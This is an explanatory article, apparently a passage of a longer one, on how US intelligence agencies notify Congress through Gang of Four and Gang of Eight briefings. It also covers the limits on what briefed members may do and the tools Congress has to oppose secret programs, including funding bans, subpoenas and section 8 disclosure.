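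Officials defend the practice by citing the "due regard" clause, which lets agencies protect sensitive sources and methods when they report to the committees. James Clapper, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the clause gave him some latitude over how, but not whether, to inform the committees. He said he would limit an initial notice to the leaders "only in the most exceptional circumstances." Leon Panetta, before becoming CIA director, said he would limit notice this way when disclosure could put lives at risk, and would try to agree with the leaders on when to brief the other members.

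The custom of consulting committee leaders first seems reasonable when it prepares for briefing the full committee. Snider, a former general counsel of the Senate intelligence committee and inspector general of the CIA, described this use at a public hearing, transcribed in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Legal Perspectives on Congressional Notification* (2009). He said that agency heads had often talked to the leaders first about how much detail to share, how many staff to clear and when to brief the full committee. He considered these talks a way of reaching the full committees, not a substitute for informing them.

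Section 3092 requires agencies to inform the committees, so some critics consider it unlawful to brief four members and never hold the second briefing. The "due regard" clause is a weak basis for telling four members about a program and telling their colleagues nothing.

Gang of Four notifications also have no deadline for reconsidering the restriction, because the statute requires reconsideration within 180 days only for covert action. David Petraeus described this rule too broadly in 2011, when he was nominated to lead the CIA and told senators that it applied to "any limited notification." According to the Congressional Research Service's 2023 report, the executive branch also gives Gang of Eight briefings on other sensitive intelligence activities, and those too fall outside section 3093's safeguards. The table compares the Gang of Eight procedure for covert action with the Gang of Four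 custom.

| | Gang of Eight | Gang of Four |
|---|---|---|
| Members | House Speaker and minority leader, Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee | Only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee |
| Basis | Federal statute since 1980 | Custom |
| Subject | Covert action | Mostly sensitive intelligence gathering |
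| Who restricts notice | The president | Executive branch officials, with the committee leaders' acceptance |
| Test | Extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests | No specific test; officials cite danger to lives, sources or methods |
| Statement of reasons | Required in writing | Not required |
| Review | Every 180 days, with full access or new reasons | Not required |
| Other committee members | Must learn that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description | Need not learn that a briefing took place |
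| Record of recipients and dates | The president must keep one | Not required |

### The attempt to take the decision from the president

In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to end the president's option to notify only eight members. Its version of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2010 would have required each intelligence committee to write its own procedures for sensitive notices. All committee members would have heard about covert actions unless their committee decided to limit a briefing. Secrecy News (2009), a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the committee's explanation that protecting secrets had to be "balanced against the constitutional requirement for congressional oversight."

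President Obama's White House objected to the change on July 8, 2009, arguing that it would undermine "a long tradition spanning decades of comity" between the branches, and warned that his senior advisers would recommend a veto. Secrecy News replied that the tradition dated only from 1980 and that Congress had already refined it in 1991. Informal briefings for a few trusted chairmen were much older, but Congress had created the president's statutory option and could repeal it.

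At the House committee's hearing that October, Snider testified that for Congress the Gang of Eight procedure "has never worked very well." He still saw a case for keeping it, and thought the committees could correct the balance through their own procedures, preferably with the administration's agreement. Frederick Schwarz, former chief counsel of the Church Committee, wanted to limit the option to emergencies that required immediate action and have long-running operations go to the full committees. His proposal would have covered a hostage rescue like the one attempted in 1980, but not years of aid to a rebel army.

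Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, offered another plan. The president would have to ask for a restriction, and the chair and senior minority member of the committee would jointly decide whether to grant it. If they disagreed, the president would get the restriction. Thornberry said both parties on the committee had agreed to this in 2008, but that it had lost its bipartisan support the following year. Snider liked the consultation it required, but he noted that it gave two people a great deal of power. Either could keep the rest of the committee uninformed by siding with the president.

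None of these proposals became law. The Senate committee kept the president's option but tightened the procedure around it, and the House accepted the Senate's version. Obama signed it on October 7, 2010. Before then, the president had to give reasons for a restricted notice, but not explicitly in writing, and could leave the restriction in place without reviewing it. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that the 2010 law added:

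- the requirement that the president report findings, reasons and significant changes to Congress in writing;
- the 180-day review;
- the notice and general description for other committee members;
- the president's duty to keep records of restricted notices.

The law also made clear that the committees could ask for the legal basis of a covert action. Congress has since made only editorial corrections to the provisions on restricted notice.

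The public does not know how well presidents have followed these rules. In 2013 Erwin listed four questions that remained open about the period since 1980: whether presidents had reserved the option for highly sensitive operations that put lives at risk, whether they had supplied the required reasons, whether they had later informed the full committees when they gave the leaders no advance notice, and whether the eight leaders had ever decided to tell the committees themselves. The records that presidents must now keep could help answer some of these questions for operations since 2010, but the statute does not require the president to publish them or give them to Congress.

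## Why are briefed members kept from taking notes or consulting staff?

In a restricted briefing, officials meet four or eight members of Congress in a room secured for classified discussion and describe a program aloud. Vicki Divoll, a former general counsel of the Senate intelligence committee and former CIA lawyer, writes in *The "Full Access Doctrine"* (2011) that officials tell members in Gang of Four briefings not to take notes or discuss what they hear with other committee members or staff. She adds that these members reportedly receive nothing in writing. Any surviving record consists of the officials' own notes and memos.

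A Gang of Eight notice creates more of a written record, because the president must report in writing both the finding and the reasons for limiting access. But the eight leaders still depend on the officials briefing them to explain what the finding means in practice.

The ban on staff has exceptions. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service wrote that agencies sometimes included the committees' staff directors in Gang of Four briefings. Roll Call's *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing* (2009) cites a newspaper report that an aide to Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, attended one on interrogation in early 2003. Staff are less likely to attend Gang of Eight briefings, because the statute lists only members of Congress, as the congressional law blog Point of Order notes in *Kathleen Clark on the "Right to Counsel" in Intelligence Oversight* (2011).

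### Where the restrictions come from

Congress has passed no law imposing these restrictions. The Congressional Research Service found no statute that stops the leaders from sharing a restricted briefing with their committee colleagues or that governs whether cleared staff may see the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded that the ban was more a convention than a binding requirement. Point of Order's *Gang Territory* (2011) found no congressional rule that prevents sharing within the committees. The chair and senior minority member of the House committee have reportedly used this freedom at times, agreeing to pass restricted information to their party leaders.

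Usually, though, the leaders have complied with terms that participants say the executive branch set. The best-known complaint came from Jane Harman, a California Democrat who became the House committee's senior minority member in 2003. As one of the Gang of Eight, she had received briefings on the NSA's warrantless monitoring of some communications inside the United States before the *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005.

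In a January 4, 2006, letter to President George W. Bush, Harman (2006) wrote that briefed members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel," or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. She said the briefings therefore did not provide effective oversight. She also argued that they were illegal because the NSA program was intelligence gathering, not covert action, and the president was therefore required to inform both full committees.

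Harman does not say in her letter who imposed the restrictions. In a later account, summarized by the legal blog Balkinization (2008), she said the eight leaders had instructions not to tell anyone else, including their staffs and other members of Congress. The White House also seems to have kept the group small. According to Harman's statement of February 2006, General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, was prepared to brief the full House committee the day after Bush publicly confirmed the program, but White House chief of staff Andrew Card refused.

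Silvestre Reyes, a Texas Democrat who later chaired the House committee, also complained that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings during the Bush administration, according to the Congressional Research Service. "We were at a huge disadvantage," he said, because the administration and the agencies "called the shots." Reyes called the system "a one-way discussion" in a 2009 interview quoted in emptywheel's blog post *EXCLUSIVE!! Pro-Torture Spooks Continue to Play Journalists for Chumps!!* (2009).

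Peter Hoekstra, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee, defended the arrangement in a House Intelligence Committee letter (2006). He said that he and Harman had received full briefings many times, under practices the committee and the president had developed. He cited a provision requiring the president and the committees to establish procedures for carrying out the reporting law. He also argued that the law requires notice to the committees, not to each member, and that chairmen customarily receive many required reports on behalf of their committees.

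Hoekstra's account makes the restrictions look more like an agreement than an order. But the provision he cited says that the president and the committees "shall each establish" procedures, and his quotation omits the word "each." That word suggests that a committee can make its own rules about who hears a briefing, without the president's consent. The Congressional Research Service also concluded that Congress meant the committees' full membership, not just their leaders, to write these procedures.

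One of the House committee's rules gives every member access to all classified papers and other material the committee receives. Hoekstra read this rule as covering only tangible items. On that reading, if officials brief two leaders aloud and leave no documents, the other committee members have nothing to request. A leader's notes might give them something to request, which would be another reason for officials to discourage notes.

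The leaders could ignore the restrictions, but the executive branch controls the briefings, and a chairman who shares information against its wishes may be told less at the next one. Point of Order suggests that some leaders also find the restrictions convenient, because a member who could not consult anyone has an excuse for not acting.

### The argument for a right to counsel

Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that Congress has a constitutional right to share restricted information with its own lawyers and other expert staff. In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight* (2011), she writes that congressional leaders have for decades gone along with excluding even staff with high-level clearances. In 2003, for example, Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, felt unable to consult its lawyers about the NSA program and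 wrote to the vice president by hand. Clark uses "counsel" to mean any expert advice, including an engineer's. She wants the committees to adopt rules stating that their leaders can consult staff when oversight requires it, including about covert actions.

Divoll argues more broadly that Congress is entitled to any information it needs to legislate, appropriate money and investigate. She bases this on Supreme Court decisions that treat the power to inquire as part of the power to legislate. In most areas of government, she adds, reporters, companies, unions and interest groups help Congress watch the executive branch. They cannot do this for secret programs, so Congress most needs information about those programs, but presidents are least willing to share it.

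The Constitution also lets each chamber make its own rules of procedure. Divoll concludes that Congress, not the president, should decide how its members and staff handle secrets. She does not count a briefing as access if members cannot use what they hear to write a law, withhold money or open an investigation. She also notes that ten or more executive branch lawyers commonly review the riskiest programs, while the committees are often not allowed to consult any lawyers.

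Divoll thinks it unwise for members of Congress to ask for the names of foreign informants, the technical details of interception systems, or the time and street corner of a planned capture. But she wants them to be told in advance that the government has decided to run a program of captures, and afterwards whether it worked.

The executive branch has never accepted this doctrine. Point of Order traces the executive's view to 1792, when George Washington's cabinet unanimously advised him that he could withhold papers whose release would "injure the public." In a 1996 memorandum, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress could not constitutionally give lower-ranking officials a right to pass national security information to its members without authorization, because such a law would take away the president's control over that information.

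Presidents of both parties have defended this control. Clark (2010), in *A New Era of Openness?*, compared how the Bush and Obama administrations responded to intelligence bills and found that both opposed requirements to disclose covert actions to the full committees. Both also opposed disclosing the executive branch's internal legal advice. A member could therefore be unable to read the government's legal analysis of a program or ask a lawyer for a separate one.

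The courts have not settled the matter. In *United States v. AT&T* (1977), a federal appeals court considered a congressional demand for records about wiretapping. It declined to treat the president's judgment about national security as conclusive, but it also rejected an absolute congressional right to documents and pushed the two sides to negotiate.

Divoll's case seems stronger on how Congress handles information it has received than on what the president must hand over. The 1996 memorandum concerned information in the executive branch. Once an official has told a chairman about a program, each chamber's power to make its own rules is a good argument that the president can no longer control whom the chairman consults. In practice, however, officials can avoid that dispute by making silence a condition of the briefing.

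Steven Cash, another former lawyer for the Senate committee, thinks Congress should stop accepting such conditions. In *The Era of Asking Is Over*, written fifteen years after Divoll's article, he argues that her doctrine was meant for a time when cooperation between the branches had failed, and that this time has come. He wants Congress to write stricter statutes and enforce them with subpoenas, its control of funding and, if necessary, lawsuits.

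### The security case

The best reason for the restrictions is that a leak can get people killed. Divoll, who opposes the restrictions, explains that a leak can expose an informant without naming them. If a newspaper prints a fact that only five people in a foreign ministry knew, that country's security service has five suspects and may kill the most likely one. The leak also discourages potential informants, who see that the United States cannot protect its sources, and makes foreign intelligence services warier of working with it.

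The risk also grows with every person who knows. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing the secret. Adding one staff member for each of the eight leaders raises the chance of at least one disclosure from about 9.5 to 10.2 percent if 100 people already know, and from about 2.0 to 2.8 percent if only 20 do. The added risk is similar in both cases. Divoll objects that even the most closely held programs rarely involve fewer than 100 officials, so a few more people would hardly matter, but a CIA officer whose informant would die in a leak could reasonably object to the added risk even if 100 people already knew.

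A member can lose notes or have them stolen, and whoever gets them learns more than they would from someone repeating a half-remembered conversation. In the CIA's early years, the agency also could not leave anything with the committees that then oversaw it because they had nowhere to store intelligence, according to a study published by the CIA. That reason no longer applies. Divoll describes vaults in the committees' secure rooms and professional security staff who monitor them, so a member's notes could stay there between briefings.

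Finally, if leaders insisted on bringing staff, a president might give them no advance notice. Carter gave none before the 1980 hostage rescue attempt, and Point of Order cites the 2011 raid against Osama bin Laden as another example. Briefing eight members without staff lawyers may be better than briefing none. This argument is strongest for short, dangerous operations and much weaker for intelligence gathering that goes on for years, because the law requires agencies to inform the committees about it anyway.

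### Does Congress leak?

*Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers*, testimony by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), records the executive branch argument that Congress "invariably leaks." Divoll replies that most leaks have come from the executive branch, but she gives no counts. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because far more people in the executive branch have access to secrets. It could produce most of the leaks even if each of its officials were more careful than the average member of Congress. It would help to know how often people with the same access leak, but leakers usually hide their identity.

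There are documented cases of disclosure by Congress. Michael Harrington leaked testimony about Chile in 1974, and someone gave the Pike committee's report to the press in 1976. In June 2009, Republicans on the House committee told a reporter on the record what they had heard at a closed hearing about interrogation. According to the newspaper story, reposted in Randy's Corner Deli Library's *Intel Firestorm* (2009), they said that harsh methods had produced information that prevented terrorist attacks. They were making a political argument, and members of Congress have more reason than most officials to do that in public.

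Staff have less to gain from publicity than members do. Clark compiled a history of congressional disclosures and concluded that the main danger comes from telling members rather than staff. Investigators have still suspected staff of leaking. In December 2018 a court sentenced James Wolfe, the Senate committee's former security director, to prison for lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information. *Forecast for June 14, 2021* (2021), an issue of the First Branch Forecast newsletter about Congress, describes another leak investigation, which focused on the House committee's Democratic staff director and ended without charges.

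Clark's finding weakens the case for excluding staff, but it may partly result from that exclusion, since staff cannot leak the most sensitive secrets if they never hear them. Even so, staff handle a great deal of other classified material, and their record with it gives little support for treating a cleared committee lawyer as a greater danger than the member she advises.

There is also evidence that Congress can keep secrets. CIA's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers* found that Congress had generally been willing to protect the intelligence it received, and that none of the problems had justified a fundamental change in the relationship. In 2025, Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said that the Gang of Eight "never leaks," according to Raw Story's *'Bananas': Dems fume as Trump freezes Congress out*. Her claim is hard to verify, and a supporter of the restrictions could answer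 that the group keeps secrets because it has only eight members.

Point of Order proposes a compromise. For restricted briefings on matters other than covert action, leaders could consult designated committee staff unless the executive branch gave a reason beforehand not to and the leaders accepted it. For covert actions, leaders would notify the president before sharing the information. If he objected, the chair and senior minority member might have to agree to overrule him, or the whole committee might have to vote. This would achieve much of what Clark wants while giving officials a chance to explain that sharing the information could get someone killed. It would also make the leaders responsible for deciding whether to share it, a decision they can now attribute to the executive branch.

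### What members lose

Without expert help, a member may not notice what officials have left out. Officials assured Harman, for example, that the NSA program complied with the law and that senior Justice Department officials reviewed it every 45 to 60 days. She later told Fox News that she had joined an ongoing process and "believed that the legal framework was set." Nobody told her that the program bypassed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law that governs intelligence wiretapping inside the United States.

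After the story broke in 2005, Harman felt free to consult outside lawyers. She called a former CIA general counsel, who she said gave her the first inkling that the program did not comply with the act. A committee lawyer could plausibly have raised the same problem two years earlier, since that required only asking how the program fitted a well-known statute. Harman supported the program and might not have opposed it even with better advice, but she could have asked the administration to justify it or change the law.

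In remarks quoted in emptywheel's *Pelosi of Hidden Memos and Covert Ops Hidden in Supplementals* (2009), Pelosi said that briefed members have only the information officials give them: "You don't even know if there are other opinions." According to Talking Points Memo's *Secrecy Much*, critics have long complained that members often cannot bring the staff who understand the technical side of a program. A member who does not know how a system works may not ask about the part that matters, even if officials answer every question truthfully.

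Members without notes also have a harder time comparing one briefing with the next. In the Valdoria example, suppose officials tell the Gang of Four in March that the CIA is paying a customs clerk for copies of shipping papers. In September, another official mentions "the clerk's help with the shipments." If the clerk is now sending missiles to the wrong port, the operation has become a covert action. A member who could reread the March wording would probably ask what kind of help the official meant, but one relying on memory after six months of other meetings could easily miss the change.

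Expert staff and notes would not expose every omission or false statement, but notes would at least help a member establish later what an official had said. In 2009 Pelosi and the CIA disagreed about a briefing on interrogation that she had received in 2002. Pelosi (2009), in *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques*, said officials had described methods they were considering for future use. A report to Congress said the briefing covered methods already used on a prisoner. Roll Call's *Reyes Slams Hoekstra Over CIA Document Demand* (2009) reports that the list of 40 briefings at the center of the dispute came from the CIA itself. Senator Bob Graham checked the list against his personal records and found that the agency was wrong about three of the four dates it gave for briefing him, according to *In Detainee Furor, a Rare Stumble by Pelosi* (2009).

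The House committee's 2009 draft bill to end the president's Gang of Eight option would also have made the CIA keep far more detailed records of its briefings, according to a news report quoted in emptywheel's *Ending the Gang of Eight* (2009). In 2010, Congress required a record of names and dates, but that record does not have to include what officials told members.

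## What can a member or committee do about a secret program they oppose?

No member or committee of Congress can veto a covert action. A 1980 law gave the committees a right to advance notice, which someone might later have read as a right to refuse. Erwin recounts that Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate's Republican leader, successfully pushed for a clause to prevent that reading. It provides that the reporting law does not make the committees' approval "a condition precedent to the initiation" of an intelligence activity.

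Congress probably could not give the committees a veto over secret programs. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Opponents of a secret program therefore have to work indirectly, and most ways of doing so require help from colleagues who may not know the program exists.

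### Objecting in private

A briefed member can object during the briefing or go to the president afterwards. Erwin writes that some observers believe an administration would have to think carefully before starting an operation the briefed leaders opposed. The leaders influence the agencies' budgets, and if the operation failed, they could say they had warned against it.

Peter Hoekstra, the former House committee chairman, said that objecting privately had worked for him. In 2009 he told the newspaper *The Hill* that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he said. Erwin's account of the interview does not identify the policy, so the claim is hard to check. Hoekstra also belonged to the president's party and ran a committee whose support Bush needed.

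Some evidence suggests that an opposition leader can succeed too. *Time* magazine reported in 2004 that Nancy Pelosi had objected strongly to a CIA plan to influence Iraq's coming election, and a senior official hinted that the administration had scaled it back under pressure from Congress. But Jay Rockefeller's handwritten protest about NSA surveillance in 2003 had no visible effect. Successful objections may be harder to find, because an operation that never starts is less likely to leak.

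In the fall of 1987, after Iran-Contra, the CIA set up monthly meetings at which the committees' leaders could raise misgivings with the agency's director, according to Snider's history for the CIA. Louis Stokes, who chaired the House committee, welcomed the meetings but warned that they could not replace notifying the full committees.

### Telling colleagues

A committee leader whose private objections fail can inform the rest of the committee, but may be told less in future briefings. The full committee can then hold hearings, assign staff and vote on the program's budget.

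Senators can also take a secret to the whole Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* traces closed meetings to the Constitution, which lets each chamber keep parts of its journal secret. Under Senate rules, two senators can force a closed session, one by making the motion and the other by seconding it. Senate Resolution 400, which created the intelligence committee, restricts what the committee's members may reveal, except in closed sessions of the Senate. In the House, a secret session requires a majority vote.

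Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, used the rule in November 2005 because he thought the intelligence committee was stalling an inquiry into prewar claims about Iraq. Within hours the Senate agreed to have six senators report on the inquiry's progress. But the issue Reid raised was already public. A senator who disclosed a secret covert action in a closed session would be telling up to 99 colleagues, many of whom would probably consider that reckless.

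### Cutting off the money

Section 3094 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* restricts how an intelligence agency can pay for its activities. It can generally spend appropriated money on an activity only in these cases:

- Congress specifically authorized the money for that activity.
- The money comes from the CIA's Reserve for Contingencies, and the CIA director has notified the intelligence and appropriations committees.
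- The agency moves money from another activity to a higher-priority one that meets certain conditions, and notifies the same committees.

An agency cannot spend anything on an activity for which Congress has denied funds.

A new covert action usually starts with money from the contingency reserve, which the CIA can draw on without asking for approval. The CIA must generally return to Congress every year for an appropriation to refill the reserve, which gives opponents a chance to object.

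The annual refill is a better check on long operations than on short ones. In the Valdoria example, suppose the CIA takes $2 million from the reserve in March to bribe the customs clerk, and the missiles go astray in April. If Congress refuses to refill the reserve that autumn, it is too late to stop the operation, and less money is left for operations that members support. A program to arm rebels for ten years is more vulnerable because it needs new money every year.

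Restricted notice makes this remedy harder to use. Erwin points out that the eight leaders would have to tell the committees about the operation before urging them not to refill the reserve. The law requires notice to four committees before the CIA uses the reserve, but that notice must be consistent with the covert action rules. A president could argue that those rules allow a narrower notice.

The Senate committee tried to use the reserve to enforce advance notice. The U.S. Senate's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991 for Intelligence Activities*, a 1989 report, proposed barring the CIA from using reserve money for any covert action if the president had withheld prior notice of it. That would have given presidents a practical reason to notify Congress, but current law has no such rule.

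Congress has stopped covert actions several times by denying them money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action*. In the winter of 1975–76 it cut off CIA aid to factions in Angola's civil war and kept a ban in place until 1985. After Iran-Contra, the intelligence committees became more skeptical of new proposals and ended funding for some of them.

### The Boland Amendments

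The two best-known bans concerned the contras, rebels whom the CIA supported against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House intelligence committee, sponsored both. The first, in 1982, prohibited the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing that government. The Reagan administration continued the aid, saying that its purpose was to stop arms shipments to rebels in El Salvador.

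Boland's second amendment made that argument harder to make. It barred intelligence agencies from spending money for the purpose, or with the effect, of supporting the contras, directly or indirectly. Boland attached it to a large spending bill, which Reagan signed in October 1984.

By then, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, had begun raising money for the contras from foreign governments and private donors. They later added profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Both intelligence committees noticed that the contras were getting substantial military supplies and repeatedly asked officials in 1985 and 1986 whether the United States was involved, but the officials denied it. The scheme became public in late 1986, after the Sandinistas shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese newspaper reported the arms sales.

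Even so, the second amendment had some effect. Reagan had to keep asking Congress for aid, and in April 1985 the House rejected his request. But many members changed their minds after Nicaragua's leader, Daniel Ortega, went to Moscow to seek military aid. Congress approved $27 million in humanitarian aid that year and a $100 million package, most of it lethal aid, in 1986. The ban on military aid lasted about two years, and the administration evaded it for much of that time.

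In 1991 Congress tried to close the gap that the White House staff had used. Under section 3094, an intelligence agency that uses money Congress did not appropriate can now spend it only on activities reported to the committees under agreed procedures. The law defines an intelligence agency as any government entity involved in intelligence activities. But the rule depends on officials reporting honestly, and officials had lied to the committees about the contras.

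A ban also requires a majority in both chambers, plus the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. Boland could assemble a majority because newspapers had already reported on the CIA's war in Nicaragua. A ban on a program that only eight members knew about would be much harder to pass.

### Subpoenas and contempt

Members need support within their committee to subpoena documents or testimony. Under rules the Senate committee has used, an investigation can begin only if at least five members request it. Members also need to know enough about a program to decide which documents to demand.

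If an official refuses to comply, the chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt but has trouble enforcing the vote. It can refer the case for criminal prosecution, but the prosecutor works for the president, and the Justice Department has long held that it need not prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's orders. The House can sue, but its lawsuit over testimony by Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, took almost two years to settle. The law that lets the Senate sue over subpoenas generally excludes executive branch officials acting in their official capacity. Each chamber can also arrest people for contempt, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

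A contempt threat can still produce a compromise. In November 1975 the House committee under Otis Pike voted to recommend holding Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in contempt, partly over records of covert actions that his department had proposed. Pike dropped the matter the next month after the White House gave the committee access to the information.

### Holding up nominees and expiring laws

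Secret programs depend on officials whom the Senate must confirm, and sometimes on laws that expire. Members can withhold their votes for confirmation or renewal without revealing what they know. In 2007 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, blocked John Rizzo's nomination as the CIA's top lawyer because of Rizzo's views on interrogation. Rizzo withdrew but remained the agency's acting general counsel.

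In June 2026 Democrats used the coming expiration of a surveillance law to fight an appointment. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was due to expire on June 12, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

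President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, who headed the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats considered Pulte unfit to oversee sensitive intelligence programs and said they would not renew Section 702 if he took over. Some Republicans separately wanted changes to the surveillance program. On June 5, an attempt to advance the renewal failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026).

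Trump then nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, an apparent concession. Democrats still voted against renewal, and the law lapsed. On June 17, Trump canceled Clayton's confirmation hearing hours before it was due to start. Roll Call's *Trump upends Senate path on surveillance authority* (2026) reports that he now required the Senate to approve Clayton's successor as prosecutor first, would keep Pulte as acting director, and wanted the surveillance law tied to a voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass.

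The Senate confirmed Clayton on July 28 by 51 votes to 47, with no Democratic support. By then Pulte had run the office for more than five weeks. On the day of the vote he announced a fifth round of dismissals and put the staff reduction at about 30 percent, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026).

The Democrats' pressure probably hastened Clayton's nomination, but it did not keep Pulte out of the job. It would have worked better if Trump had wanted the law renewed more than he wanted Pulte. The lapse also did less immediate damage than critics suggested, including Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, who said that it had "basically blinded our intelligence community." A court approves the collection each year, and its existing orders remain valid after the law expires. They run until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in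 *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

Section 702 was still lapsed on November 20. By then the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress met in January, and Wyden was holding out for major reforms. He told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them. An expiring law may therefore be more useful for changing the program it authorizes than for influencing an appointment.

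### Publishing a secret over the president's objection

Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400 allows the Senate to make classified information public even if the president objects. Point of Order (2014) describes the first four steps:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the executive branch supplied the information and wants it kept secret, the committee consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders. The Senate added this step in 2004.
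3. The committee notifies the president and waits five days. If the president does not object, it can publish.
4. To object, the president must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
5. The committee can then vote to refer the question to the full Senate, which considers it in closed session. The Senate can approve the disclosure, reject it, or leave the decision to the committee.

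The president can delay publication by objecting, but a majority of senators can overrule the objection. The CIA nevertheless called the procedure "as good as the Executive branch could have hoped for" in a 1976 analysis, although it thought section 8 might raise constitutional questions.

As of 2014, the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8. Senator Bob Graham, a former chairman of the intelligence committee, tried to start the process in 2003 to publish a withheld part of Congress's report on the September 11 attacks. That part concerned support the hijackers had received inside the United States. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reports that the committee's two leaders refused without a committee vote, citing testimony from intelligence officials. The public did not see most of the withheld part until 2016. In 2014 the committee chose to negotiate with the executive branch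 over its study of CIA interrogation instead of using section 8.

The House has a similar procedure, and its intelligence committee used it in 2018. The Republican majority voted to release a memo alleging that the FBI had misused its surveillance powers against a former Trump campaign adviser, and Trump approved the release within days. When the committee then voted unanimously to release the Democrats' reply, Trump refused to approve it until the Democrats agreed to remove some passages. The committee did not ask the full House to overrule him, so neither release tested whether Congress would publish a secret against a president's wishes.

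### What a member can reveal alone

A member can also disclose a secret without the committee's consent. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. It prevents prosecutors and courts from punishing members for legislative acts, which include speeches, votes and committee work.

Mike Gravel, a Democratic senator from Alaska, relied on the clause in 1971 to publicize the Pentagon Papers, a top secret history of US decision-making on Vietnam. Newspapers had begun printing excerpts, and the government had gone to court to stop them. On the night of June 29, Gravel convened a subcommittee on public buildings and grounds, which he chaired. He read aloud from the papers for hours and put the rest into the subcommittee's record. He then arranged for Beacon Press, a Boston publisher,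 to print them as a book.

A federal grand jury investigating the leak subpoenaed one of Gravel's aides. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Speech or Debate Clause protected both men from questions about the hearing, because an aide who helps with a legislative act has the same protection as the member. The clause did not protect the arrangement with Beacon Press, since private publication was not part of the Senate's work. The grand jury could also make the aide testify about crimes by other people, such as whoever had supplied the documents, as long as the questions were not about legislative acts.

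In the Valdoria example, the Speech or Debate Clause would protect a senator from prosecution for describing the bribe in a speech on the Senate floor, but not for giving a reporter a copy of the finding. It would not protect an official who had illegally given her the information, and the speech would still endanger the clerk.

The clause also does not stop a chamber from censuring one of its members by majority vote or expelling one by a two-thirds vote. Under section 8, the Senate's ethics committee investigates unauthorized disclosures of intelligence and can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion.

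In practice, Congress has punished members lightly for disclosing secrets. The Senate did not discipline Gravel. After Michael Harrington leaked the testimony about Chile in 1974, the House Armed Services Committee cut off his access to its files, but the ethics committee dropped the case because the hearing had not been properly closed. In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan officer linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. The ethics committee found the House's secrecy rules ambiguous, so it did not punish him.

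### What eight leaders can do without colleagues

The table shows whose help each remedy requires and who would have to learn about the program.

| Remedy | Whose help is needed | Who must learn the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Protest to the president | Nobody | Nobody new |
| Tell the full committee | Nobody | Committee members |
| Force a closed Senate session | One other senator | The senators who attend |
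| Refuse to refill the CIA's reserve | A majority in at least one chamber | At least the intelligence committees, in practice |
| Pass a ban | Both chambers, plus the president or two-thirds of each | Enough members to win the vote |
| Enforce a subpoena | The committee, then usually the full chamber | Committee members, and others in outline |
| Hold up a nominee or expiring law | Enough votes to block it, or a leader who controls the schedule | Nobody |
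| Publish under section 8 | A committee majority, then the Senate if the president objects | Eventually everyone |
| Reveal it in a floor speech | Nobody | Everyone |

If the eight leaders keep the secret among themselves, they can protest or delay legislation. The Speaker or Senate majority leader can keep a bill the president wants off the floor for weeks and give the public a different reason for the delay. But only those two of the eight have that power, and when one party controls the White House and both chambers, both belong to the president's party. The group's four minority members, who may be the most likely to object, would then have to rely on persuasion or take the secret to someone else.

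## When has Congress been told late, on one side only, or not at all?

Members of Congress cannot protest, delay or reveal an operation they do not know about. In 1984 the Reagan administration told the Senate Intelligence Committee almost nothing about the mining of Nicaragua's harbors, and it later hid arms sales to Iran from both intelligence committees for more than a year. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration attacked Iran twice and Venezuela once, and some or all of the Gang of Eight learned of two of those attacks only afterwards. The operations of the 1980s were covert and the later attacks were open military operations, so different rules applied.

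### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

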